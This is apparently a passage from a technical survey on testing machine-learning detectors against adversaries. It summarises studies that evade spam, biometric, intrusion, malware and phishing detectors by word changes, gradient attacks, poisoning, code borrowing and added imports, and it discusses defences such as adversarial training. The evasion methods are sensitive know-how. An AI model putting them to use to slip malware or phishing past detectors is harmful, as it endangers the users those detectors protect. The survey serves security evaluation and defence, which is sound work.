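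The simulated spammer knows every weight in the filter and may change up to n words in each message. She can add a word that lowers the message's spam score or disguise one that raises it. To lower the score as far as possible, she goes through the vocabulary from the largest absolute weight to the smallest and makes every change that helps until she has made n changes.

Suppose a message scores 6 above the threshold, and the best available changes lower the score by 4, 3, 2 and 1. After one change the message is still 2 above the threshold, and after two it is 1 below. The filter catches this message when n is 0 or 1 and misses it when n is 2 or more. For a linear filter, no other set of n changes lowers the score further, so the test finds the worst case for these messages and this limit.

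Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly, so a designer using an ordinary test would have little reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength. This fits Li and Vorobeychik's finding that detectors facing an adversary tend to need more features than cross-validation suggests.

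At low false positive rates, every filter's detection rate fell to zero after 30 to 50 word changes, with the exact number depending on the filter. Even a threshold that blocked nearly a tenth of legitimate mail would have caught none of the altered spam. This is consistent with the lower medians of 10 to 34 words in the Hotmail experiment, because a median describes a typical message, while 30 to 50 changes were enough for every message in the test to evade the filter.

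### A login that checks a face and a fingerprint

Some biometric systems check two traits, and designers commonly believed that an impostor would have to fake both. Biggio and colleagues tested this belief on scores that NIST published for 517 people. Each score measures how closely a submitted face or fingerprint matches the one on file.

The tested system combines the face and fingerprint scores through likelihood ratios. For each trait, it estimates how much more probable the score is for the genuine user than for an impostor. It then multiplies the two ratios and accepts the login if the product exceeds a threshold. Suppose the fingerprint score is 10,000 times as probable for the genuine user, while the face score is 50 times as probable for an impostor. The product is 10,000/50, or 200, so a system with a threshold of 100 accepts the login even though the face is a poor match.

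Biggio and colleagues considered a threshold at which the system accepts 90% of genuine users and one impostor in 1,000. They then gave every impostor a perfect fake of one trait.

| Impostor's attempt | Share of impostors accepted |
|---|---|
| No fake | 0.1% |
| Perfect fake face | about 10% |
| Perfect fake fingerprint | about 70% |

The adversary in this test knows much less than the spammer. She knows whom she is impersonating and which traits the system checks, but not how it combines them, and she gets no feedback. Her advantage comes from how she can change a single feature.

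Biggio and colleagues simulated fake fingers and masks by replacing the impostor's score for one trait with a genuine user's score. This assumes that the copy matches as well as the real trait, which they noted may be too pessimistic. The result refutes the claim that faking one trait is never enough, but the acceptance rate for a real silicone finger depends on its quality. The replacement scores came from the roughly 100 genuine users in the test set, so the percentages are less precise than a reader might expect from the large number of impostor attempts.

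### Poisoning an intrusion detector

In the third example, the adversary causes false negatives by poisoning the training data. An anomaly detector learned normal web traffic from 20,000 packets, using only how often each of the 256 byte values occurred in a packet. The simulated adversary added training packets with the same byte counts as her planned intrusions. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of a parameter that controls how closely the model fits individual packets. The closer fit performed slightly better without an attack, but worse once about 1% of the training packets came from the adversary. The looser fit's performance barely dropped until she supplied more than 30% of the packets.

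### Evasion by following the gradient

The spammer's method of working down a list of weights fails against a nonlinear detector because the effect of one change depends on the others. For a time, this seemed to help the defender. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, and that their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the detector was robust because its nonlinear transformation is hard to invert.

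Biggio and Roli's group saw that an adversary does not need to invert it. She needs only the gradient, a list of how fast the score rises as each feature increases. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they first presented in 2013, built an attack on this idea. If g(x) is the detector's score and x⁰ is the original malicious input, the adversary's problem is to

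minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the amount of change and d_max is the limit. She starts at x⁰ and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the step takes her past the limit, she moves back to the nearest allowed point. She repeats this until the score stops improving. When features are counts or yes-or-no values, she instead picks the allowed change that best matches the gradient's direction.

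This adversary keeps lowering the score after her input has crossed the boundary. An input that barely passes could be blocked if the designer lowered the threshold slightly, or if the adversary had worked from an imperfect surrogate. Suppose the detector blocks scores above 0, and the surrogate's scores are off by up to 1. An input that scores −0.1 on the surrogate may score 0.9 on the real detector and be blocked, but one that scores −3 will pass because its real score is at most −2.

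### A pull towards legitimate data

Descending the gradient can lead the adversary into a region with hardly any training data. Training does little to fix the detector's score there, so the score may level off before the input passes. An input may also pass the surrogate in such a region and fail against the real detector. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term, which rewards similarity to known legitimate inputs:

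F(x) = g(x) − (λ / n) Σ k((x − xᵢ) / h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples xᵢ. The function k is largest when x equals a sample and shrinks as the distance between them grows, and h controls how quickly. In the PDF experiment below, k was e^(−distance/10), so a legitimate file that differs from x by 10 keywords adds 0.37 to the sum, and one that differs by 50 adds less than 0.01.

The weight λ sets how much the similarity matters. Suppose version A of a file scores −0.2 but resembles no legitimate file, so its average similarity is 0.001. Version B scores −0.1 and has an average similarity of 0.05. With λ at 0, the adversary prefers A. With λ at 10, F is −0.21 for A and −0.6 for B, so she prefers B. With the extra term, she usually has to change more features to reach the same score.

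Biggio and colleagues illustrated the difference on handwritten digits, using a linear classifier that separates threes from sevens. With λ at 0, the attack turned a three into an image that the classifier labelled a seven but that looked little like one. With λ at 10, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

### Malicious PDF files

In the main experiment, Biggio and colleagues randomly split 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files into training and test sets of 500 files each, and repeated the split five times. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so the simulated adversary could only increase the counts, by adding up to 50 keywords.

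With full knowledge and no similarity term, the adversary got nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine with 5 to 10 additions. She usually began by repeating one keyword, "/Linearized", because a linear detector's gradient is the same everywhere and this feature had the largest useful weight. Evading a nonlinear support vector machine took somewhat more additions. Neural networks seemed much more robust until Biggio and colleagues added the similarity term, which made evasion much more successful, but the term made the attack on the linear detector less efficient.

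In the limited-knowledge (gray-box) test, the adversary trained a surrogate on 100 files labeled by the detector, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on. Without the similarity term, her success rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge.

Biggio and colleagues reported the false negative rate at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Each test set held only about 250 legitimate files, so one or two files determined the threshold. The collapse of the linear detector is too large to be an effect of such a small sample, but small differences between detectors in this experiment mean little.

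### What later evaluations found

Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack themselves and confirmed that nonlinear PDF detectors can be evaded after all. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF-based attacks, follow-up work applied the same formulation to executable programs and to images classified by deep networks.

The neural networks' apparent robustness came from a failure of the attack, as Biggio and colleagues recognised at the time. The last step of such a network squeezes a raw score h into the range from 0 to 1:

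g = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

The slope of this function is g(1 − g). At g = 0.5 the slope is 0.25, but at g = 0.9999 it is about 0.0001, 2,500 times smaller. If the network rates a file as almost certainly malicious, small changes to the file hardly affect g, and the search stops almost at once, even though the file may be only a few keywords away from passing.

The same mistake recurred in tests of defences. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) reports that many defences seemed robust only because they made gradient attacks fail, and that more rigorous tests broke them. It offers six indicators that detect such failures automatically and applies them to more than 15 models.

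Rounding can make an attack fail. Many attacks designed for images produce fractional values, which a tester must convert to 0 or 1 when the features are yes-or-no. Suppose an attack raises ten absent features to 0.4 each. Rounding to the nearest whole number sets them all back to 0, which restores the original input. The tester could instead set features to 1 one at a time, starting with those the attack changed most, until the detector labels the input benign.

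In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tried a method of this second kind on Android malware detectors. One well-known attack on an ordinary neural network succeeded 49% of the time with the better of two standard rounding methods and 100% of the time with the new one.

They also built a new attack for yes-or-no features that uses the raw scores instead of the squeezed ones. They tested it on a hardened detector whose reported accuracy had stayed above 83% under 15 earlier attacks, even when those attacks could change any number of features. The new attack evaded the detector 36% of the time with fewer than 10 changed features, 90% of the time with up to 50, and 95% of the time without a limit.

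These results show that a white-box test gives an upper bound on the loss of performance only if its attack is close to the best possible one. The attacks on the linear spam filters met this condition because the best n changes were easy to compute. A successful attack on a neural network shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but an attack may fail only because the search was poor.

### A fixed false positive rate

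The choice of performance measure can also hide an evasion. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so a false negative rate is only informative at a stated false positive rate. Evasion does not change legitimate inputs, so the tester can use them to set the threshold for a chosen false positive rate before the attack and keep it fixed.

In the spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues used a measure that covers a range of thresholds. It is the area under the plot of detection rate against false positive rate, counting only false positive rates from 0 to 10%:

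AUC₁₀% = ∫ TP(FP) dFP, from FP = 0 to FP = 0.1

TP is the detection rate, and a perfect filter scores 0.1. The measure ignores thresholds that no mail provider would use, but its 10% limit on the false positive rate is still generous. Suppose one filter catches no spam at false positive rates below 1% and all spam at higher rates. It scores 0.09. Another catches 85% of spam at every false positive rate and scores 0.085. The first filter scores higher, even though it is useless to a provider that can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.1%.

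In 2025, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised a competition with stricter rules to compare Android malware detectors in a realistic setting. Each detector could flag at most 1% of 5,000 legitimate apps. It then had to detect 1,250 malicious apps after an adversary had changed up to 25, 50 or 100 features in each. The adversary knew the features, which numbered almost 1.5 million, and could query the detector for its scores without limit.

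In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe the winning entry, a hardened detector built from neural networks. They also ran two standard decision-tree methods, XGBoost and random forest, through the same test. The table shows the share of malware that five of the detectors caught.

| Detector | False positive rate | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
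| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM, a hardened linear detector | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| DREBIN, an ordinary linear detector | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| XGBoost | 0.12% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.40% | 54.4% | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% |

Detectors held to the same limit on false positives can still have different false positive rates. DeepTrust's rate was just under the 1% limit, while DREBIN's was about a third of the limit, so DREBIN could have lowered its threshold to catch more malware. That would narrow the gap between them, though probably not close it. The limit did prevent a more misleading comparison. One of DeepTrust's component networks, tested alone, caught 47% of the malware after 25 changes, more than DeepTrust itself, but it also flagged 1.7% of legitimate apps, so it would not have qualified.

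### A range of attack strengths

The competition also shows why detectors need to be compared at more than one attack strength. XGBoost caught far more malware than random forest before the attack but less after 25 changes. The detection rates of DREBIN and SecSVM differed by only 2 percentage points before the attack and by more than 14 after 25 changes. At 100 changes the gap had shrunk to about 5 points, because SecSVM's rate had also fallen by more than half.

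Biggio and Roli argue that a security test should set a limit on change and let the adversary lower the detector's score as far as she can within it. They contrast this with the common practice in image research of looking for the smallest change that alters the label. They say the smallest changes support a guarantee only for an average amount of change.

Biggio and Roli's preference seems too strict when the adversary has full knowledge and the tester records the result for every input. The smallest successful change to a file is the point at which the detector starts to miss it, so a tester can count the files missed at each size of change and draw the whole curve. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi report their results this way. The preference makes sense when the adversary uses a surrogate, because the real detector may well catch an input that barely passes the surrogate.

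### Splitting the data by date

A detector in use always classifies inputs newer than its training data. The spam experiment therefore used older mail for training and newer mail for testing. The Android competition used apps from 2017 to 2019 for training and apps from 2020 to 2022 for testing. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead split apps from 2011 to 2018 at random, so some training apps could be newer than the test apps. This probably made their detectors perform better before the attack than they would in use.

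Testing a detector on data split by date doesn't replace simulating an attack. In a separate part of the competition, entries classified unaltered apps from four successive periods and were scored on roughly their average F-measure over time. DREBIN scored highest, at 0.793, just ahead of DeepTrust at 0.782. Yet DREBIN lost all detection after 100 deliberate changes.

Other studies divide their test data more finely. *TIF* (2025), a paper on slowing the ageing of malware detectors, sorts its test apps by date into ten segments of equal size. But the cause of the ageing is harder to isolate. McFadden and colleagues point out that malware changes partly because its writers are trying to avoid detection. A test on newer malware therefore includes some evasion, though that evasion was aimed at other detectors, as in Brückner and Scheffer's tests on old mail.

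### From a vector back to an input

In the spam experiment, the adversary can fairly easily turn an altered vector back into a working message by adding a word or misspelling an existing one. This is also fairly easy in the PDF experiment, since she can raise the count of "/Comment" by inserting comments, and the format lets her append new objects without disturbing the old ones. However, one addition may raise several counts at once, so she cannot always set each count separately.

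With some features, most feature vectors don't correspond to any input. Suppose a detector counts every sequence of three letters in a text. Changing one letter removes up to three sequences and creates up to three new ones, so an adversary cannot raise one count this way without changing others.

*Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026) tests three linear detectors against a simulated adversary that can shift each feature by up to 0.10. Their F-measure fell by 68% to 84%, mostly because they missed more malware. But a real app can't have a value of 0.10 for a feature that records whether it asks for camera access.

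Even when a feature vector matches a real input, it does not show whether that input still works. The intrusion detector used only the frequency of each byte value, so shuffling a packet's bytes did not change its vector. Biggio and colleagues relied on this for the poisoning attack, since the adversary could shuffle an intrusion's bytes to make a harmless packet and add it to the training data. Neither the detector nor a tester who looks only at vectors can tell the two packets apart.

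An experiment that changes feature vectors can overstate how easily an adversary evades a detector. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues note that an evasive vector does not guarantee a functioning app. The competition had a separate test in which the attack modified the apps themselves.

Such an experiment can also underestimate evasion, because it tests only the changes that the adversary model allows. In the spam experiment, the model allowed a limited number of added or disguised words. It did not cover moving the text into an attached image, as spammers did in 2005, which removes nearly every suspicious word at once.

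## Experiments that must keep the malware or web page working

An evasive feature vector is useful to an adversary only if she can make a file or page that has this vector and still serves her purpose. Testing this takes far more work than editing vectors, and few researchers have done it. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) reported that of more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning over six years, roughly 40 were on malware. In many of those 40, the researchers changed only feature vectors.

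### Feature vectors that match no page

Suppose a phishing detector uses two features, the number of links on a page and the share of them that lead to other sites. It blocks a page if this score is above 0:

score = 20 × share of external links + 0.1 × number of links − 5

A phishing page with ten links, four of them external, scores 8 + 1 − 5 = 4. A tester who edits only the feature vector can lower the share of external links from 0.4 to 0.05 and leave the number of links at ten. The score falls to −3, and the tester records a false negative. But no page can have this vector, because 5% of ten links is half a link.

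The adversary could reach a share of 0.05 by adding 70 links that point to her own site, but the page would then have 80 links and score 1 + 8 − 5 = 4, the same as before. Adding links alone cannot bring the score below 0.65. If she can also redirect three of the external links to her own site, the original page scores −2 and passes.

A detector can compute a feature vector from any page, but there is no general way to compute a page from a vector. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Gradient-based evasion works well on images because the adversary can set each pixel separately. With software, she can use the gradient to find which features to change, but not how to edit the program to change them.

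### Four conditions for a working evasion

Pierazzi and colleagues write z for the real object, φ(z) for its feature vector and T for the sequence of changes the adversary makes. If g is the detector's score, she wants to

minimise g(φ(T(z)))

subject to four conditions:

1. The available transformations must include every change in T. Some attacks, for example, only add code, because removing any could break the program.
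2. T must preserve the object's semantics, which for a program means its behaviour. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the condition refers to a chosen set of tests. The original and the changed object must give the same result on every one.
3. T(z) must be plausible to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judgement.
4. T(z) must be robust to preprocessing. If the defender first deletes code that never runs, for instance, the deletion must leave T(z) unchanged.

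Meeting these conditions usually alters features that the adversary did not mean to alter. If she adds a call to a system function, she may also have to add valid inputs for the call and the libraries it depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues call the results side-effect features. If x is the original vector and δ the intended change, the new object's vector is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. In the phishing example, δ lowers the share of external links and η raises the number of links. Side effects can also help the adversary, but with software she generally cannot calculate them in advance. If she aims for a score well below the threshold, she has some margin to absorb them.

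Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real evasion can exist only if an evasive feature vector exists. A tester who shows that no permitted vector evades the detector has therefore ruled out real evasions too, as long as the test permits every vector that a real object could have. Conversely, an evasive vector guarantees a real evasion if the adversary knows valid changes that can set each feature to any permitted value. The phisher who can only add links does not meet this condition, so she cannot reach the evasive vectors even though they exist.

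### Which limits on the adversary are realistic

The four conditions do not specify how strict each one should be. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort attacks by what the adversary must preserve and look for a real case of each kind.

| What the adversary must supply | Example |
|---|---|
| Any input at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that checks the owner's face. |
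| Any input that carries a certain content or payload | A spammer delivers an advertisement, or a malware writer delivers a working attack. |
| Any input that looks unsuspicious | A banned visitor wears a disguise past a face-recognition camera and human guards. |
| A given input, altered but with its content intact | A pirate streams a boxing match that viewers can still enjoy. |
| A given input, altered so slightly that nobody can tell | They found no compelling example. |

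Most research on defences for image classifiers assumes something close to the last row. Gilmer and colleagues also criticise two papers on malware detection for limiting how many features the adversary may change. They find it implausible that a malware writer would start from a randomly chosen existing program, let alone change only a few of its features. She can use any program that delivers the payload, and some viruses already encrypt their payload and vary the code that decrypts it.

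Gilmer and colleagues don't require malware to look convincing to a person, whereas Pierazzi and colleagues count plausibility among the conditions for every attack. Whether malware needs to look plausible seems to depend on whether a person examines the file. If a detector passes a program automatically, perhaps nobody will look at it. But if an analyst does look, they may notice something odd about the program, and then the evasion won't last long.

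Most of the experiments below alter existing malware or phishing pages, so the adversaries they simulate have less freedom than real ones. A high evasion rate is therefore strong evidence that a detector is weak, but a low rate is evidence only that it withstands the changes the researchers tried.

### Early attacks on working files

Research on PDF malware was among the first to use working files. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov's nonlinear detector, Hidost, resisted almost all of their own attacks. In 2014, they sorted attacks by how much the adversary knows about the detector. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) contrast this with their own focus on where in the system the adversary can make changes.

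In 2016, Xu, Qi and Evans attacked Hidost and a second detector, PDFrate, without using any knowledge of how either worked internally. Their program added and removed parts of malicious PDF files at random, then used the results to choose which variants to develop further. To check that a variant was still malicious, they opened it in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) and looked for the original's malicious network activity, which is a stronger check than confirming that the file opens.

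The attack also showed that the presence of font objects strongly influenced the detectors' decisions. Fonts may be more common in legitimate documents, but they do not make a file harmless, and an adversary can easily add them. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender can just as easily stop using such a feature, so an attack that depends on it may not work for long.

They also reviewed attacks on malware detectors. Grosse and colleagues (2017) and Yang and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors for Android apps, and Kolosnjaji and colleagues (2018) and Rosenberg and colleagues (2018) attacked detectors for Windows programs.

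| Attack | Change | Why the program should still work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | Extra entries in the app's list of permissions and components | The code stays the same. | A defender can find and remove unused entries. |
| Yang | Code moved and modified within the app | The researchers installed and ran each app. | The changes broke most of the apps. |
| Kolosnjaji | Extra bytes at the end of the file | The program never uses them. | A defender can strip them. |
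| Rosenberg | Extra system calls that have no effect | Monitoring showed the original calls and their results unchanged. | The changes leave traces that simple checks can find. |

### Android apps with borrowed code

Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack to meet all four conditions. It copies pieces of code from legitimate apps into a malicious one, so that the malicious app gains features the detector associates with legitimate software. Each piece is copied with everything it needs to be valid code. The added code never runs, so it doesn't interfere with the malicious behaviour, and the attack makes it hard for automatic analysis to discover that the code is unused.

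Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN and SecSVM, two of the detectors from the Android competition. SecSVM is hardened by spreading its weight over more features. The adversary knew everything about both detectors. The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious, and modified only the malware that the detector under test had caught.

| | DREBIN | SecSVM |
|---|---|---|
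| Malicious apps in the test set | 5,952 | 5,952 |
| Caught before the attack | 5,330 | 4,108 |
| Share of these for which the attack produced an app | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Share of the produced apps that evaded the detector | 100% | 100% |

The attack failed to produce some apps because of bugs in a research tool, and Pierazzi and colleagues leave these cases out of their success rate. If these cases count as failed attacks, DREBIN's detection rate falls from 90% to about 9%, and SecSVM's from 69% to about 14%. When the adversary aimed for a wider margin, the tool failed more often, on 15% of the apps for DREBIN and 27% for SecSVM, but every app the attack did produce evaded detection.

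The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which they call a smoke test. This can show that an app is not badly broken, but not that it still steals data or sends messages. For that, they argue that code that never runs cannot interfere. The argument is convincing, but it is weaker evidence than observing the malicious behaviour, as Xu and colleagues did.

Evading SecSVM required changing many more features than evading DREBIN. Yet the altered apps were much the same in both cases by measures such as size and complexity, and most stayed within the range of legitimate apps. The number of changed features is a poor measure of the adversary's effort because one piece of borrowed code can change many features at once. The competition in the previous section limited this number, so SecSVM's lead over DREBIN there may overstate how much harder it is to evade in practice.

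Pierazzi and colleagues split their apps at random instead of by date to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of changes in malware over time.

Producing an altered app usually took less than 100 seconds, and the researchers concluded that a service selling such apps is a realistic threat. The experiment supports the claim that such a service is feasible, but it doesn't measure how many malware writers do anything similar, because the researchers attacked every app the detector had caught.

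McFadden and colleagues usually succeeded with only a surrogate and a few queries, so this kind of attack does not require full knowledge of the detector.

### Windows programs with added imports

A Windows program contains a list of imports, the operating system functions it may call. Many detectors use this list as a feature because a program that imports file-encryption functions, for example, differs from a text editor. An adversary can add imports without changing the existing ones.

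In *Learning to Look Benign* (May 2026), Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues tested how well this works for the adversary. They collected 3,799 Windows files, of which 678 were malicious and the rest came from five kinds of legitimate software, such as office and security tools. The detector combined four classifiers to predict each file's category. The adversary knew the features and had similar training data, but did not know the detector's parameters. For each malicious file, a trained model chose imports that would make the file look like the kind of legitimate software it already resembled most.

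The table shows the share of malware that the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

| Imports added | Chosen by the trained model | Most common in the target category | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Random additions had almost no effect, as the theory of random and chosen changes suggests. With 20 chosen imports, 99% of the files that evaded the detector were classified in the intended category. The 30% figure is an average over runs that varied widely (standard deviation of 18 percentage points), and each run tested only about 100 malicious files.

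All of these results come from feature vectors. Dautartas and colleagues also altered ten real malicious files, adding 50 imports to each, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. Every file still triggered at least 12 engines.

The test on real files is a useful addition, but it leaves two of the four conditions in doubt. Dautartas and colleagues argue from the way they altered the files that these still work, but don't report running them. The alteration also adds sections to each file and reroutes its existing calls. Pierazzi and colleagues had criticised Rosenberg's attack for a similar change to the import mechanism, because malware is known for such changes and defenders can look for them.

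It is also unclear how much of the drop was due to the choice of imports. Some antivirus engines recognise known files by their exact contents, so any change to a file might have prevented some detections. Submitting copies with 50 random imports would have shown how many.

These figures also cannot show whether Windows detectors are easier to evade than Android ones. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed an adversary who knew everything about the detector, while Dautartas and colleagues assumed one who knew less. Dautartas and colleagues also do not report how often their detector flagged legitimate files as malicious.

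### Changing the page or changing the vector

Apruzzese and colleagues compared changes to real phishing pages with changes to feature vectors, using the same detectors and pages for both. They trained 18 types of detector by combining two collections of pages, three learning algorithms and three sets of features: the web address, the page's code, or both. For each collection, they attacked 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught. They repeated the experiment 50 times.

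In the attack that takes the least effort, the adversary knows some of the features but nothing about the model. She makes a simple change to the page, its address or both, without querying the detector to see whether it helps. The results varied greatly among detectors that used features of both the page and its address. On one collection, logistic regression's detection rate fell from 86% to 36%, while the rates for a random forest and a neural network fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the other collection, the attack again defeated logistic regression, but it had only a small effect on the neural network and no measurable effect on the random forest.

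A blind change can also make detection more likely. One random forest that used only web addresses caught 56% of the pages before the attack and about 84% afterwards, because it rated the new addresses as more suspicious than the old ones.

Apruzzese and colleagues then changed the features inside the detector, whether or not any page could have them. This defeated most of the detectors that used all the features. On one collection, detectors that used only the page's code missed every phishing page, but changing the pages themselves affected those detectors much less. A tester who changed only the features would have seriously overestimated how easily this adversary could evade the detectors.

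The researchers also tried to predict how a real change to a page would alter all of its features, and applied the predicted values directly. Sometimes this had about the same effect as the real change, which suggests that experiments on vectors can be accurate if the tester understands how the features depend on one another. But one neural network withstood the predicted changes better than the real ones, so an experiment on vectors can also underestimate evasion.

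Apruzzese and colleagues defend earlier experiments on vectors against criticism from Pierazzi and colleagues. They argue that even an impossible vector is realistic if the adversary can alter data inside the detector, for instance on a device she has already compromised. They are right, but that is a different and much more expensive attack. They themselves consider it very unlikely in phishing, where most attempts fail and attackers keep their spending low.

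The low-effort attacks can be more effective than these results suggested. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024), an extension of the study, tested 24 changes to a page's code. The most effective change was invisible to visitors and, on one collection, cut the detection rate of a random forest that used all the features from 94.5% to 3.7%. Changes that visitors would clearly notice had little effect on most detectors.

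Some changes to the pages harmed the detector more than direct changes to the features did. This is consistent with the theorem that every real evasion has an evasive feature vector, because the adversary who altered the features also did not know the model and guessed badly.

The 3.7% figure is for the best of 11 invisible changes, and a phisher without feedback would not know which one to use. But she could make 11 versions of the page with little effort, and only one has to pass.

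Yuan and colleagues also tested their changes on eight detectors from a yearly contest run by security companies, using the contest's ten phishing pages. The most effective invisible change lowered two detectors' average phishing probability from about 0.9 to 0.02, and two others' to about 0.5. For the remaining four, the average rose slightly. Phishers usually do not know which detector their victims have, so they cannot be sure that such a change will help.

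### Whether evasive pages still fool people

A phishing page that evades the detector must still deceive its visitors. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested whether such pages do so in two user studies, each with 235 people in the United States. Every participant judged screenshots of 15 pages, one for each of 15 well-known brands. Seven of the pages were legitimate. In the first study, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. In the second, the researchers had altered four to evade their own detector, and the other four were real phishing pages that had got past a commercial one. The researchers' detector caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and had a false positive rate of 4%.

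| Phishing page | Share of judgements that recognised it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered: new background image | 50% |
| Altered: small images added at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered: password visible while typing | 56% |
| Altered: spelling mistakes added | 85% |
| Real page that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Three of the four alterations made no statistically significant difference to how easily people recognised the pages as phishing, so a phisher could use them to evade the detector without losing many victims. The fourth, spelling mistakes, made pages much easier to recognise.

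The participants' comments help explain why. Among the comments Yuan and colleagues analysed, 74% of those on misspelled pages mentioned the mistakes, but only 4% of those on pages with a new background mentioned the background, although it covered far more of the screen. People who often visited a brand's real site were slightly worse at judging pages that carried its name, perhaps because familiarity made them overconfident.

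The participants knew the study was about phishing and were probably more alert than people reading their email, so Yuan and colleagues treat the recognition rates as upper bounds. The comparison between the two studies is less certain than the comparisons within the second, because different people took part and a misspelled page may have made participants suspicious of the next one. The real evasive pages also covered only eight of the brands, which may explain some of the difference between 63% and 51%.

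Multiplying the detector's error rate by people's gives a rough estimate of how much an alteration helps a phisher. The detector misses 2% of ordinary phishing pages, and participants failed to recognise such pages 49% of the time, so only about 1% of attempts would get past both. Misspelled pages got past participants 15% of the time, but this figure covers only pages that had already evaded the detector. Even spelling mistakes, the most noticeable alteration, would increase the phisher's success if they got more than about 7% of her pages past the detector.

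## Experiments on defences

Most of the detectors in the last two sections had little protection against an adversary who adapts to them. Researchers have proposed many defences. To judge one, a tester needs to know how often attacks still succeed when the adversary knows about the defence, and how many more legitimate inputs the detector flags because of it. The second figure matters because a detector could avoid all false negatives by flagging every input.

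### Adversarial training

The best-known defence adds simulated attacks to the training data. McFadden and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min_θ E [ max_{x′ ∈ Δ(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a training input with label y, f_θ is the detector with parameters θ, and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x the adversary could produce. The loss L grows as the detector's score moves away from the correct label. The inner maximum is the loss on the version that helps the adversary most, and E averages this loss over the training data. The goal of training is to find the parameters that minimize this average.

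Suppose a designer must choose between two settings of a detector, and a malicious program has two altered versions. Setting A has a loss of 0.1 on the original, 0.2 on the first altered version and 3 on the second. Setting B has losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the original, so it selects A. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss, so it selects B, whose worst loss is 0.6 compared with 3 for A. But nobody can search all of Δ(x), so adversarial training uses a simulated attack to estimate the maximum. If that attack never finds the second version, A's worst loss appears to be 0.2, and adversarial training also selects A.

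How well the defence works therefore depends on the attack used in training, and a fair test needs a different attack. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, points out that existing evaluations of adversarial training for malware used the same attack methods for training and testing. Rullo cites an exception by Zainab and colleagues, who found that adversarial training did not consistently protect detectors against a range of attacks.

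McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android malware detectors in 15 rounds. In each round, a program with full access to the current detector's scores learned to evade it, and the researchers added the evasive apps it found to the training data, labelled as malware. They then repeated the process with a greedy attack, a version of Pierazzi and colleagues' method that always adds the borrowed code that lowers the score most. The table shows how often each attack evaded the hardened detectors.

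| Detector | Trained on learned attack: learned attack | Trained on learned attack: greedy attack | Trained on greedy attack: learned attack | Trained on greedy attack: greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| HCC, a neural network | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
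| Average of all seven | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

A random forest trained on the greedy attack looks safe when tested against that attack, but the learned attack evades it ten times as often. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because the greedy attack keeps choosing from a small set of code pieces while the learned attack tries many combinations as it trains. However, HCC, one detector trained on the learned attack, missed half of the malware under the greedy attack.

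The advantage of variety shrank when the adversary gained code pieces that had not been used in training. McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors again with only half of the available pieces. When the adversary was limited to the same half, the learned attack evaded detectors trained on it 8.7% of the time and detectors trained on the greedy attack 49.5% of the time. When the adversary could use all the pieces, these rates rose to 91.3% and 96.1%.

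Hardening also made the detectors worse on unaltered apps at first, lowering their average F-measure in the first month of use from 0.804 to 0.748. SecSVM's score fell the most, from 0.787 to 0.608, while the random forest's fell by only 0.015. The F-measure combines false positives and false negatives, so these figures do not show how many more legitimate apps the detectors flagged.

### Features the adversary cannot change

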